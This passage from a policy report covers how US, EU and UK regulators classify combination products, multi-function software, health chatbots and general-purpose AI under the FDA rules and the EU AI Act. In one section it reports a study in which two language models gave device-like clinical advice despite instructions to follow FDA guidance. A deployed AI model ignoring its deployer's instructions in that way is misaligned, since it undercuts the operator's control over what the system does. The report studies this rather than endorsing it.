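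The FDA agreed that Vanilla SilQ, a contrast drink, appeared to meet the definition of a device, but regulated it as a drug. The agency wanted the same rules for all contrast agents, and some work chemically and can only be drugs. It argued that it could choose either classification because almost any device also meets the broader definition of a drug.

Writing for a federal appeals court in *Genus Medical Technologies LLC v. United States Food and Drug Administration*, Henderson (2021) rejected that argument. The device definition is narrower than the drug definition, so it prevails where both apply. Otherwise the FDA could regulate any device as a drug, and the three device classes that Congress had matched to different levels of risk would mean little. The judges were especially troubled that the agency could not say where its discretion would end.

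The FDA had some reason to want consistency. In *Bracco Diagnostics v. Shalala* (1997), which Collyer cited in 2012, a court criticized the agency for treating products "identical in all material respects" differently. But consistency can mean applying the same rules to products with the same use or to products that work the same way. The FDA chose the first, and in 2021 the court held that the law required it to consider how products work.

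Henderson limited the ruling by making an exception for combination products and leaving close cases to the FDA's expertise. She also left open whether Vanilla SilQ was a device, because the definition covers an "instrument, apparatus, implement" or similar article and it isn't obvious that a drink qualifies. Judge Cornelia Pillard agreed with the result but thought the two definitions partly overlapped, so some products could properly fall under either.

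In August 2021, Craven's *After court defeat, FDA shifts to regulating some drugs as devices* reported that the agency would soon begin to implement the decision. But in December 2022, Congress specified in section 3621 of a government spending law that contrast agents, radioactive drugs and over-the-counter monograph drugs are drugs and not devices. (Monograph drugs are non-prescription products, such as many sunscreens, that companies can sell if they follow a standard set of conditions.) Epstein Becker Green's *Congress Clarifies the Regulatory Classification of Contrast Agents, Radioactive Drugs* notes that this covers sunscreens that only reflect ultraviolet light and have no chemical action. The law firm had filed a brief in the case supporting the FDA's classification.

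Congress thus replaced a test of how a product works with a list of product types. An earlier bill would also have covered eye droppers packaged with the drugs they dispense, but the final law left them out. The *Genus* ruling still limits the FDA for every product not on the list.

### Late answers from other centers

Once the FDA has chosen a lead center, a good review depends on that center getting help with the parts it knows less about. In 2014 the Combination Products Coalition gave the agency a survey in which companies described centers that coordinated poorly and confused or delayed reviews. The FDA's planning office investigated the complaints, and Robert Califf, then a deputy commissioner, endorsed the resulting report in *Combination Product Review, Intercenter Consult Process Study* (Califf, 2015).

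The office ran four focus groups, two at the drug center and two at the device center, and held 18 interviews with managers, lawyers and other staff. It had four main findings:

- The centers had different timelines, review practices and data requirements, so reviewers did not share a sense of what was urgent.
- They kept their records in separate systems, and reviewers could not get into each other's quickly.
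- Staff were often unsure where to send a request, and many requests were incomplete or vague.
- The lead center did not pay for the time that another center spent on its request.

The last finding gives reviewers a reason to put their own center's work first, and the office reported that they sometimes did, although most groups were still meeting their deadlines. Consultations had also increased sharply since the FDA began tracking them in 2003, while new applications for combination products had stayed fairly steady since 2007. The instructions for consultations dated from 2004, and some newer reviewers may not have known they existed.

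Like most interview studies, this one identified problems but did not measure them. It recommended better guidance, easier access to records, updated instructions, a directory of contacts and a way to track time spent on consultations. In 2016 the FDA revised the process and set timelines for it.

Eastern Research Group, the consultancy that also assessed the FDA's designation procedures, later measured performance against those timelines. It examined 86 consultations, in all of which the drug center asked the device center for help:

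| Step | Share on time |
|---|---|
| The drug center sent its request within the recommended 7 to 14 days of receiving the application | 56% |
| The device center assigned a reviewer within the recommended 9 to 17 days of that receipt | 38% |
| The device center finished by the date the drug center had asked for | 34% |

Some of the delay carried over from one step to the next, because the device center could hardly assign a reviewer on time when a request arrived late. It assigned reviewers to 53% of requests within two to three days of the request. The requested completion dates were not legal deadlines. Device staff considered some unreasonably short and sometimes negotiated new ones, or emailed their answers before sending them officially.

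The causes were much like those of 2015. Drug center staff sent requests to the wrong group, and device center staff received too little information and had trouble getting into the drug center's databases. A computer system introduced in May 2019 had made submitting requests harder for many people. Companies noticed the delays mainly when the device center's comments arrived close to or after an important meeting or the end of the 30-day safety review before a trial.

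### Did anyone get hurt?

The worst failure of a lead-center system would be an injury caused by the part of a product that the lead center understood least. Neither lawsuit involved an injured patient. The two studies covered timing, workload and communication, and did not count injuries. They found that advice was often late, but did not show that this let a dangerous product pass review.

Proving such a case would be difficult. One would have to show that the device center, had it been in charge, would have caught a fault that the drug center missed. An injury caused by a failed spring in a drug-led injector would not be enough to show this. The drug center would probably have consulted device reviewers anyway, and the failure would be much evidence against the assignment only if they advised too late or the drug center ignored their good advice, not if their advice was bad.

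Delay could also harm people by keeping a useful product from them. The aluminum producer Alcoa and the United Steelworkers union filed briefs in the Prevor litigation, which suggests the wash mattered to industry and workers. But in 2015 the FDA had still not reviewed its safety or effectiveness, and would not until Prevor applied to sell it. We can't tell from the dispute alone how many burns the wash might have prevented.

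### The case for the existing process

Eastern Research Group concluded that the FDA's designation, consultation and application reviews were all "fundamentally sound". The consultations gave the drug center the expertise it needed, even when they were late, and drug center staff generally thought the work was good once a reviewer had the request. Companies were also mostly positive about application reviews. The consultancy recommended modest improvements, such as clearer requests and easier database access, and did not propose a new way to assign products.

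This FDA-commissioned assessment is useful evidence that the system works tolerably in ordinary cases, but weaker evidence about disputed ones. Its samples were too small for tests of statistical significance. Most companies reported no difficulty with informal requests for an assignment, and the complaints came mainly from companies that had received an answer they didn't want. Some could not find out who had reviewed their product or which data the decision was based on, and wondered whether the right experts had been involved. Prevor had made a similar complaint about missing reasons, and a judge agreed with the company in 2012.

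### Four causes of failure

The failures have different causes, and only some of them come from the use of a primary mode of action.

When one regime costs much more than another, even a small disagreement over classification can be expensive. Genus estimated that seeking clearance for Vanilla SilQ as a device would cost about $60,000, while winning approval as a drug would cost more than $500,000, plus over $186,000 a year after that. Application fees still differed widely in fiscal year 2023, at $19,870 for a standard 510(k) and $3,242,026 for a new drug application with clinical data. Epstein Becker Green names such fees as a main reason that small companies fight over classification. The FDA can waive the first drug application fee for a business with fewer than 500 employees, but annual fees of more than $400,000 per drug remain. Any rule that placed a whole product in one of two such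 unequal regimes would give companies the same incentive to fight over classification.

The method itself has trouble when a product's purpose is disputed, because nobody can say which part contributes most without first saying what it contributes to. In 2013 the FDA merged two purposes into one, so it no longer had to explain which was primary. The Washington Legal Foundation, which supported Prevor in court, warned that most products would have a single purpose if the FDA described purposes so generally. Collyer declined to rule on future products. National Law Review's *Court Rejects FDA's Interpretation of the Statute's Device Definition* (2014) pointed out that the agency might therefore still choose a description that favored the result it wanted.

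The FDA cannot entirely avoid classifying products before it has evidence of how they work. A company wants to know its lead center before it designs expensive trials, but the evidence of how its product works may come from those trials. In Prevor's case, the FDA acknowledged that it was answering a "hypothetical question" about whether the wash, if it prevented burns, would do so chemically. The agency had told the court that it must often classify products early and quickly, but Collyer replied that it still had to apply the words of the law. The studies that companies can now propose under section 3038 may help, but they take time and money, and small companies have little of either at that stage.

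Weak coordination has little to do with how the FDA picks the lead center. Even if the FDA picked the center responsible for the riskiest part, that center would still need advice on the other parts from colleagues with their own deadlines and databases. More reviewers, shared records and credit for time spent on other centers' products would address most of the staff complaints in both studies.

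## How do medical regulators treat software and chatbots with several functions?

When software has several functions, the FDA regulates only those that are medical devices, but it checks whether the other functions could make them less safe or effective. This works well for an app with a few separate parts, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot, because one model produces all the answers and the company may say that none of them are medical advice.

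### Reviewing one function among several

The rule comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which also removed five kinds of software function from the legal definition of a device. *What does the advent of generative AI mean* (DiAngelo, 2024) lists them: administrative support such as scheduling, encouragement of a healthy lifestyle, electronic patient records, the storage and display of test results, and some software that informs care. Software for records or test results loses the exemption if it interprets the data to help diagnose or treat someone.

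Many products combine a function that is exempt from device regulation with one that is still regulated as a device. Congress added section 520(o)(2) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act to cover these products. The FDA "shall not regulate" the exempt function as a device, but it "may assess the impact" of that function on the device function when judging the device function's safety and effectiveness.

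The FDA's 2020 guidance on multiple function products extends this approach to hardware and to functions that are legally devices but that the agency doesn't review before sale, or for which it has chosen not to enforce the rules. The guidance groups all of these as "other functions". It has the company assess whether each one affects the safety or effectiveness of the function under review and, if so, whether the effect could be harmful.

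To answer the first question, the company looks for connections between the functions, such as one supplying data for the other's calculations, or the two sharing code, memory, a processor or a screen. If the effect could be harmful, the company has to describe it in its application, include it in the hazard analysis and test for it. If the effect is only beneficial, the company can leave it out unless it wants to claim the benefit on the label. If there is no effect, the company only has to keep a record of its reasoning, which an FDA inspector may ask to see.

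One hypothetical product in the guidance diagnoses traumatic brain injury by combining electrical signals from the user's brain with answers to an electronic questionnaire. The device functions are recording the signals, analyzing them to reach a diagnosis, and presenting the result. The questionnaire and the ordinary computer that runs the software are other functions.

The questionnaire affects the diagnosis because the algorithm uses the answers. The effect could be harmful, since a wrong answer might lead to a wrong diagnosis. The company therefore has to show that it has limited inaccurate entries and that the algorithm can detect them. It must also show that an ordinary computer has enough power and a large enough screen. The FDA reviews this evidence but doesn't evaluate the questionnaire or the computer separately.

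In another example, a cosmetic device delivers energy to the body, and an optional app sends treatment records to cloud storage for a doctor to read later. The app can't transmit anything while the device is delivering energy, so it has no effect on the treatment. The company doesn't need to submit any documents about the app.

A product can therefore reach the market with functions that the FDA has never assessed, and the agency says it will make this clear in its public summaries. If an update to one of those functions could significantly affect the device function, the company may need to make a new submission. The company also can't avoid reporting a patient's death or serious injury just because it isn't sure which function was responsible.

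This is close to layered duties, and it avoids some of the trouble Prevor had, because nobody has to decide what the product mainly is. But it requires telling the functions apart. The FDA asks companies to separate the function under review from the others as far as possible, for instance by partitioning code and data, so that the function is easier to review independently. A chatbot has little to separate, because the same parameters produce a birthday message and an answer about chest pain. A change meant to improve coding could therefore also alter the health answers. If the FDA treated those answers as a device function, the provider would probably have to retest them whenever it changed the model.

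### Software modules in the EU

The EU gets a similar result by dividing software into modules. MDCG 2019-11, guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, applies device law only to the modules that have a medical purpose. In a hospital program, for example, a module that calculates drug doses could be a device while the billing module is not. The manufacturer must identify the boundaries between modules. If a medical module works with others, the combination must be safe, and the other modules must not impair the medical module's performance.

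The EU is stricter when one device has several uses. Under its Medical Device Regulation, if more than one classification rule applies to a device's intended purpose, the strictest rule decides the class. EU law therefore sets duties module by module, but uses something like the riskiest-use rule within each module. This gives manufacturers a good reason to put a risky function in its own module.

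A general-purpose model can be part of a regulated medical device in the EU. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* identifies Prof Valmed as the first product based on a large language model to gain formal approval, in 2025, as a Class IIb device, the second-highest class. It uses a version of ChatGPT to help clinicians search a curated database of medical guidelines and published literature. Its purpose is much easier to state than ChatGPT's because its task is narrow and its sources are fixed.

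Even so, the underlying model can do far more than the device is meant to do. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that this conflicts with the EU's approach to risk management, in which a provider defines, estimates, reduces and monitors the risks of its device. Fine-tuning a model for one medical task doesn't remove its other abilities, and the provider may not know all of them.

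### Health questions and intended use

If someone asks a general chatbot whether pain in the left arm could be a heart attack, it may give the same answer as a regulated symptom checker. Whether the chatbot is a medical device depends mainly on its intended use, much as a system's status under the EU AI Act depends on its intended purpose. If a company sells the chatbot as a writing and research assistant and its terms tell people not to use it for diagnosis, it can argue that the chatbot isn't a medical device, however many people ask about their symptoms.

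A disclaimer may not settle whether a chatbot is intended for medical use. Under US rules, intended use is the objective intent of the people legally responsible for a product's labeling. The FDA can infer that intent from what they say and from how they designed and distribute the product. A company that trained its chatbot to take a medical history would have more trouble claiming it never meant to offer a health function.

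Medical disclaimers in chatbots' answers have also become rare. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) tested successive generations of models on 500 medical questions and looked for phrases warning that the answer was no substitute for medical advice. These appeared in 26.3% of answers in 2022 and in 0.97% in 2025. When models interpreted mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. A company's terms can therefore rule out medical use while its chatbot answers medical questions without a warning.

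AI companies now also offer products specifically for health. In January 2026, OpenAI began inviting people to share their medical records with its chatbot (Aguilar, 2026, *OpenAI invites you to upload medical records to ChatGPT*). The resulting product, ChatGPT Health, differs from most health chatbots, including Amazon Health AI, because it is not tied to a regulated health care provider or insurer (Petrie-Flom Center, *AI in Medicine*).

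General wellness products are largely outside the FDA's oversight, so a product with "health" in its name isn't necessarily a medical device. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Eases Wellness Device Regulation, But Marketing Is Still Key* gives the example of a smartwatch that suggests a short walk after a long spell of sitting. That watch is a wellness product, but one with the same hardware and advice would not be if its maker claimed that it helps treat type 2 diabetes.

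### The FDA's 2024 paper on generative AI

The FDA set out its difficulties with this approach in FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion paper for its Digital Health Advisory Committee. The agency wrote that developers generally don't intend foundation models, its term for general-purpose models, to be medical devices. But if another company builds one into a product with a medical purpose, that product may be a device. The paper sorts products that use generative AI into three groups:

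| Legal position | Examples |
|---|---|
| Not a device | Training tools for health professionals; administrative support for a clinic |
| Possibly a device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules | Health reminders for patients with chronic diseases |
| A device that the FDA oversees | Diagnosis or treatment recommendations for a particular patient, whether the user is a professional or the patient |

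Much of what people ask chatbots seems to fit the last row, but a product belongs there only if it meets the definition of a device, which again depends on its intended use.

The FDA was also concerned that a product could move from one group to another without anyone planning it. It imagined an app that lets a user enter an herb and a drug and reports any interactions described in the medical literature. The agency generally doesn't enforce device rules against such apps. A version that uses generative AI might also recommend a different drug, which would be a new device function. Or it might invent an interaction, in which case it might still not be a device but would be riskier than a version without generative AI.

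Similarly, software meant only to summarize a doctor's appointment could add a diagnosis that the doctor never made. DiAngelo points out that this could happen without the FDA knowing. It is also unclear how a regulator would treat a product that met the definition of a device at some times and not at others.

Regulators would still face problems after deciding that a product is a device. Companies that build on someone else's model may not know what data it was trained on, and may not control when it changes. The FDA considered it unreasonable to expect anyone to test every possible input. It also thought many generative products would have difficulty qualifying for the cheaper 510(k) route, even when an older device had the same intended use, because their technology is likely to raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

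### Looser guidance and a new discussion paper in 2026

On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced its guidance on wellness products and on clinical decision support (software that helps someone make a medical decision). Foley & Lardner's *Digital Health Policy* (2026) describes both changes as relaxing the rules and as relevant to AI chatbots. According to Aguilar, the agency now accepts that software giving a single output, such as one recommended diagnosis, isn't necessarily a device. But the exemption for decision support applies to software for health professionals, so it doesn't directly apply to a chatbot that advises patients.

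Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, described the policy more broadly. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA* quotes him as telling companies that if their software "is simply providing information, they can do that without FDA regulation". An interview doesn't change the law, however, and his wording seems to exempt most chatbots, even those that recommend changing a patient's treatment, because a recommendation is also information. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) describes the revisions as more measured than some people had expected and notes that they contain no comprehensive policy on AI.

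The FDA's most recent statement is a discussion paper released on August 18, 2026. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency would assess the risk of each function on two scales. The first is what the function does, from giving information to acting on its own, and the second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives a health risk score as an example at the low end of the first scale and prescribing medication as one at the high end.

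Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the paper also raises the possibility of stricter controls on functions for patients, who are less likely than doctors to notice a mistake. A chatbot that explains blood tests to the public might then need closer oversight than the same model doing the same job in a hospital.

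The FDA suggests evaluating products before sale with a "competency assessment" loosely modeled on how doctors train and qualify. A company would first test its product on benchmarks and then confirm the results in a clinical setting. The agency also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if companies monitored their products closely afterwards. Its reason is that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large" for the usual testing to be practical, as quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026).

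For products built on another company's model, the FDA would still evaluate the finished device, not the model. But the model's developer could give the agency a confidential file about the model, and device makers could refer to that file with the developer's permission. This would ease one of the problems from 2024, which is that device makers have to answer for models they can't examine. A developer that doesn't want to be involved in medical regulation could decline to provide a file.

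The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open the most important issue for general chatbots. Covington notes that the FDA doesn't explain which generative functions are devices, or how the two scales correspond to device classes I, II and III. The FDA states that the paper changes no policy and doesn't address whether its ideas would need new legal powers. Comments closed on October 19. A spokesperson for the health department told MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance.

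### The UK workshop on intended purpose

British law also relies on the use the manufacturer intends, as shown by its labels, instructions and promotional material. On February 5, 2026, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) held a workshop on how well this approach works for language models. Participants came from companies, the health service, universities and patient groups. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports their views, which are not the agency's policy.

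Delegates at the workshop discussed two products. TORTUS listens to medical consultations and writes the notes, and its maker has registered it in Class I, the lowest class of medical device. Numan offers an AI health coach called Nu as a wellness tool, outside device law, but plans to have it explain users' blood test results. Delegates thought Nu might become a device once it began to interpret an individual's medical data. For TORTUS, the difficulty was deciding when a tool that organizes notes starts to support a diagnosis.

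Delegates found the boundary hard to draw because it depended on context. Telling someone to walk 10,000 steps a day is usually lifestyle advice, but they felt it could be medical advice for a patient taking obesity medication. They also couldn't tell from the current rules whether model output describing a user as anemic is a diagnosis, or whether describing the user as having low iron would be any different.

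Delegates thought wording mattered a lot. In their view, telling a user "You have this disease" would probably make a product a device, while "You may have this disease" would not, because it leaves the decision to the user. This seems a weak test for a chatbot. A company could add "may" to every answer without making any of them safer, and a frightened user might ignore the word. The test is also hard to reconcile with the UK's rules for products that are already devices, under which even an indicative diagnosis can count as direct diagnosis if the user is a layperson.

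Delegates were firmer about disclaimers. They didn't think a sentence such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice" should keep a product outside device law if the product gave medical advice. They wanted whether the law applies to depend on what the product does and the risks it poses. They also wanted technical limits, such as turning off diagnostic answers in a tool that isn't meant for clinical use.

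But those limits could push users toward general chatbots, which can answer questions that a regulated health app refuses. Delegates therefore recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. That would remove the unfair competition, but it would also take away a source of information that many people use, and delegates did not explain how to enforce it. A milder proposal was for companies whose products are close to being medical devices to publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why their product isn't a device and how they keep it from becoming one. The MHRA could not enforce this either, since it has no authority over products that aren't devices.

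### Do instructions keep a model out of device territory?

A company that wants its chatbot to stay outside device law could instruct it not to give device-like advice. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether such instructions work. They used a range of clinical scenarios to simulate how a clinician might use two popular language models, neither of which the FDA had authorized for decision support. They then compared the answers with the FDA's criteria for when decision support counts as a device.

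An earlier version of the paper, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024), found that both models readily produced device-like advice despite instructions to comply with FDA guidelines. Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* adds that this happened most often in simulated emergencies. That makes some sense, because vague answers are least useful in an emergency. Stricter obedience would not always be safer, since a bystander whose companion has collapsed may be better off with specific instructions than with a refusal.

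The experiment shows that an instruction did not reliably control those two models, which date from 2024 or earlier, and no replication on newer models appears to have been published. Current models generally follow instructions better, so they might comply more often, but companies have also made them more likely to answer health questions. Since the FDA changed its criteria in January 2026, recommending a single diagnosis no longer necessarily makes software a device, so some answers that the study counted as device-like might not count today.

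The study is also narrower than its title may suggest. Weissman and colleagues saw a need for regulation "if LLMs are formally deployed for clinical use", which would not cover every chatbot that can answer a medical question.

### Should a general health chatbot be a device?

Supporters of regulation want the rules to depend on what a product does. The Petrie-Flom Center, a health law center at Harvard, argues that if OpenAI "wants to play doctor, it has to play by the rules". In its view, the company knows that people routinely ask its original chatbot about their health, and ChatGPT Health lacks a real commitment to their safety and privacy. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck*, by Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues, argues more narrowly that medical device rules should apply to language models that provide therapy-like functions, and cites documented harms, including suicides.

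An FDA advisory panel considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for treating major depression. RAPS reports that the panel was hesitant to recommend it without a clinician's oversight for higher-risk patients, including children and people at risk of suicide. People can have the same kind of conversation with a general chatbot without a prescription or a clinician's oversight. ECRI, a nonprofit that studies patient safety, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*. The ranking is based on specialists' judgment, not a count of injuries.

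Opponents argue that device law would make useful products worse. *Health AI Exposes Regulatory Rot at the FDA*, from the libertarian advocacy group Free the People, points out that general chatbots escaped regulation because their makers didn't intend them for health care. A company that now improves one specifically for diagnosis supplies evidence of a medical purpose and takes on a legal risk. A company's safest course is therefore to leave the chatbot's medical ability alone, or to improve it without saying so. This is a fair criticism of a rule based on intent, although it could equally support a rule based on what the product does.

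In the randomized study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), 1,298 people tried to identify the condition in ten medical scenarios and decide what to do. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used ordinary sources such as internet searches. JUCM reports that the models assessed the scenarios accurately when researchers tested them alone, but the people using them made no better decisions than the control group.

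So a high score on a medical exam is weak evidence that a chatbot will help a worried person at home, and a regulator that tested only the model would have missed the problem. This is a reason for some outside testing with real users. But nobody requires approval for an internet search, and it is hard to justify applying all of device law to a chatbot merely because it works no better than a search. All three models are also old, and newer ones may be better at asking users for the details they leave out.

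Section 520(o)(2) would allow the FDA to regulate some of a chatbot's functions as a device and not others, though much of this debate assumes that the whole chatbot must be either a device or not. The FDA could treat personal diagnosis and treatment advice as a device function. It would then have no authority to regulate drafting or coding as a device merely because the same chatbot offers them, but it could still examine how they affect the health answers.

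As with any layered duties, the harder problem is deciding when the health duties apply. If only advertised functions count, a company takes on more duties by launching a dedicated health product than by letting people ask the same questions in its ordinary chatbot. If actual use counts, nearly every popular chatbot has a health function, and its provider would need to monitor conversations closely enough to know how people use it. Monitoring people's private health questions also carries risks.

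## Should the whole system be regulated according to its riskiest use?

The EU AI Act applies its high-risk duties to a whole system if any of the system's intended purposes is on the Act's high-risk list, however rarely people use it for that purpose. The Act therefore regulates a system according to its riskiest use, but counts only the uses the provider intends. Whether a chatbot that people can use for almost anything is high-risk depends largely on how regulators determine what its provider intends.

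### Two ways to become high-risk

The first way, in Article 6(1), concerns products that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as toys, lifts, vehicles and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it against the safety rules.

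According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), software can be a safety component either because its provider intends it to prevent danger or because its failure would put people or property in danger. For example, software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently qualifies if a fault could produce carbon monoxide, even though saving energy is not a safety function. Software that only plans heating times around a family's habits does not qualify, because a fault would mean a cold house or a larger bill. Since the second test depends on the effects of failure, a provider can't avoid it just by describing its product differently.

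The second way, in Article 6(2), depends on Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as scoring exams, sorting CVs for recruitment and deciding who can get a loan. The list does not include drafting, coding or ordinary health advice. Health advice is high-risk mainly when the product is a medical device that needs outside assessment.

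### The exemption for minor tasks

A system with an Annex III use can still escape the high-risk category. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), the Act makes an exception where the risk of harm is not significant, which may be the case if the system has no material influence on the decision. Article 6(3) accepts four kinds of task. In a recruitment office they might look like this:

- A narrow procedural task, such as converting résumés to one file format.
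- Improving work that a person has already finished, such as polishing a recruiter's written assessment.
- Detecting departures from earlier decisions, such as a sudden change in one recruiter's ratings, without replacing the recruiter's judgment.
- Preparing for an assessment, such as filing applications by vacancy.

The exemption never applies if the system profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things such as their work performance. Secure Privacy says that a provider relying on the exemption must document its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database.

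The exemption probably doesn't help a general-purpose assistant much. It depends on what the provider intends the system to do, and an assistant that will reformat a résumé will usually also rank applicants, which looks very much like profiling.

Respondents to the consultation on the draft guidelines asked for both broader and narrower exemptions. In *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), BSA, a trade group for business software companies, wants the procedural exemption to cover software that checks whether applicants have the experience a recruiter has specified, if a recruiter reviews the result. CDT Europe, a digital rights group, wants no exemption for any system that materially influences a decision, even if it seems to meet one of the four conditions. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, the group is worried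 about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on software. CDT Europe's position seems stronger, because a recruiter with 500 applications is unlikely to review the 400 that the software has marked as unqualified.

### The Council's 2022 text

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems into levels of risk. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, later added a chapter on general-purpose models.

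The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It proposed that a general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system would have to meet the high-risk requirements, once the Commission had adapted them to such systems. This test was stricter than one based on intended purpose because it depended on what people could do with a system.

But under the Council's approach, the requirements would not apply if the provider explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions or accompanying information. The provider had to do this in good faith, and the exclusion did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. A provider that learned of misuse had to take proportionate steps to prevent more of it.

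Read literally, these conditions would have exempted almost no popular chatbot, because a company with millions of users has good reason to expect that some are recruiters. But a lenient regulator might have accepted a standard disclaimer in the instructions, and the text gave little indication of which reading would apply.

The final Act does not contain these articles. Lawmakers put duties on general-purpose models instead, and left general-purpose systems to the ordinary test of intended purpose. A recital says that such systems can be high-risk by themselves, but the Act doesn't explain how to determine the intended purpose of a product that its provider sells for general use.

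### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

Under paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, a general-purpose system is high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for a wide range of tasks and settings without consistently ruling out high-risk uses or restricting what the system is for. Those uses then count as part of its intended purpose. The assessment starts from everything the provider has written about the system, including instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policies, sales material and technical documents.

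Under paragraph 12, if a company advertises "help with any task", hiring is an intended purpose unless the company has excluded it. Without that paragraph, one could conclude that hiring is not an intended purpose, because the company has specified nothing about it.

The European Commission adds that this will be the case "in particular" where high-risk uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" given what the system can do. That wording is awkward because the Act separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) objects in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) that companies will struggle to tell the two apart. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) notes that, under the draft, foreseeable misuse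 is not in itself part of the intended purpose.

The two statements can be reconciled, but the result is a little odd. A recruiter who ranks résumés with the assistant is misusing it if the provider has properly excluded hiring, and using it as intended if the provider has not, even though the applicants face the same risk in both cases.

Paragraph 12 also covers disclaimers. Banning high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote those uses. The provider must describe any limits clearly, concretely and coherently in all its materials. DLA Piper (2026) notes that many providers of general-purpose AI explicitly mention recruitment, legal research or public sector decisions in their marketing, and thinks this "may set a high bar" for them.

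BSA's *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026) goes further. It argues that paragraph 12 turns a test of purpose into a test of capability, because no provider can technically block every foreseeable high-risk use. Providers surely can't block every such use, but paragraph 12 doesn't require them to. It concerns how they describe their systems' limits. A very capable system can stay out of the high-risk category if its documents are consistent.

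BSA wants the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses, but that might not achieve much. The preceding sentence already makes a broadly marketed system high-risk if its provider excludes no uses, and it doesn't mention foreseeability. Deleting the later sentence would also remove a company's best argument that only realistic uses should count.

### Combined systems and agents

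A provider might also try to avoid the category by dividing the work among several small systems, each with a minor task. Paragraphs 75 and 76 of the draft are meant to prevent this. As DIHK summarizes them, several AI systems count as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. A component that does procedural or preparatory work can remain exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not generate, structure or feed outputs that influence the assessment. The same principle applies to agentic systems if the agents' linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

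Suppose a company uses four agents to fill a vacancy. The first collects applications from an inbox, the second copies each applicant's work history into a table, the third scores the applicants, and the fourth books interviews with the people a manager picks. The scoring agent is plainly high-risk. The copying agent might be exempt if it stood alone, but the scores depend on what it puts in the table, so here it is part of the high-risk system. The booking agent may be separable, because it acts after the manager has chosen whom to interview. The collecting agent is harder to classify, because it has no influence on who gets the job if it forwards every application, but it has some if it discards applications as spam.

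Real products are often harder to divide than this. appliedAI Institute's *The hidden first step of AI Act compliance* describes a recruitment platform whose overall purpose is probably high-risk, although some of its features would be low-risk by themselves. One company supplies the platform, others supply specialized modules, and the employer adds its own plug-in based on a language model.

BSA complains that the maker of a harmless component could take on high-risk duties because of what someone else builds with it. This is a reasonable worry about who should be responsible, because the maker of a file converter can't know that a customer has connected it to a scoring agent. DIHK objects that "material influence" is vague, and that every AI system in a combined system may become high-risk if the combined system profiles people.

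Treating linked components as one system is easier to justify than the rule in paragraph 12, because the components affect the same decision. If the copying agent leaves out five years of someone's experience, that person may not get the job. An assistant's birthday messages don't affect its résumé rankings, but under paragraph 12 both belong to a high-risk system if hiring is one of the assistant's intended purposes.

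### Where the guidelines stand

The Commission does not appear to have adopted final guidelines as of early December 2026. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July, and BSA was still asking for revisions in September. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gives the end of 2026 as the target for adoption, while SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* reports no formal timetable. The final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably follow them.

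The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for products under Annex I now apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly, although a chatbot that gets a new model every few months probably wouldn't stay exempt for long.

### The invented assistant under the draft

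The assistant from the beginning has five functions, of which sorting job applications makes up 1% of use. Its classification depends on what its provider has written:

| What the provider's materials contain | Result under the draft |
|---|---|
| "An assistant for any task", with no mention of hiring | High-risk |
| A ban on hiring in the terms of service, and a sales page about a recruiter who ranks résumés with the assistant | High-risk |
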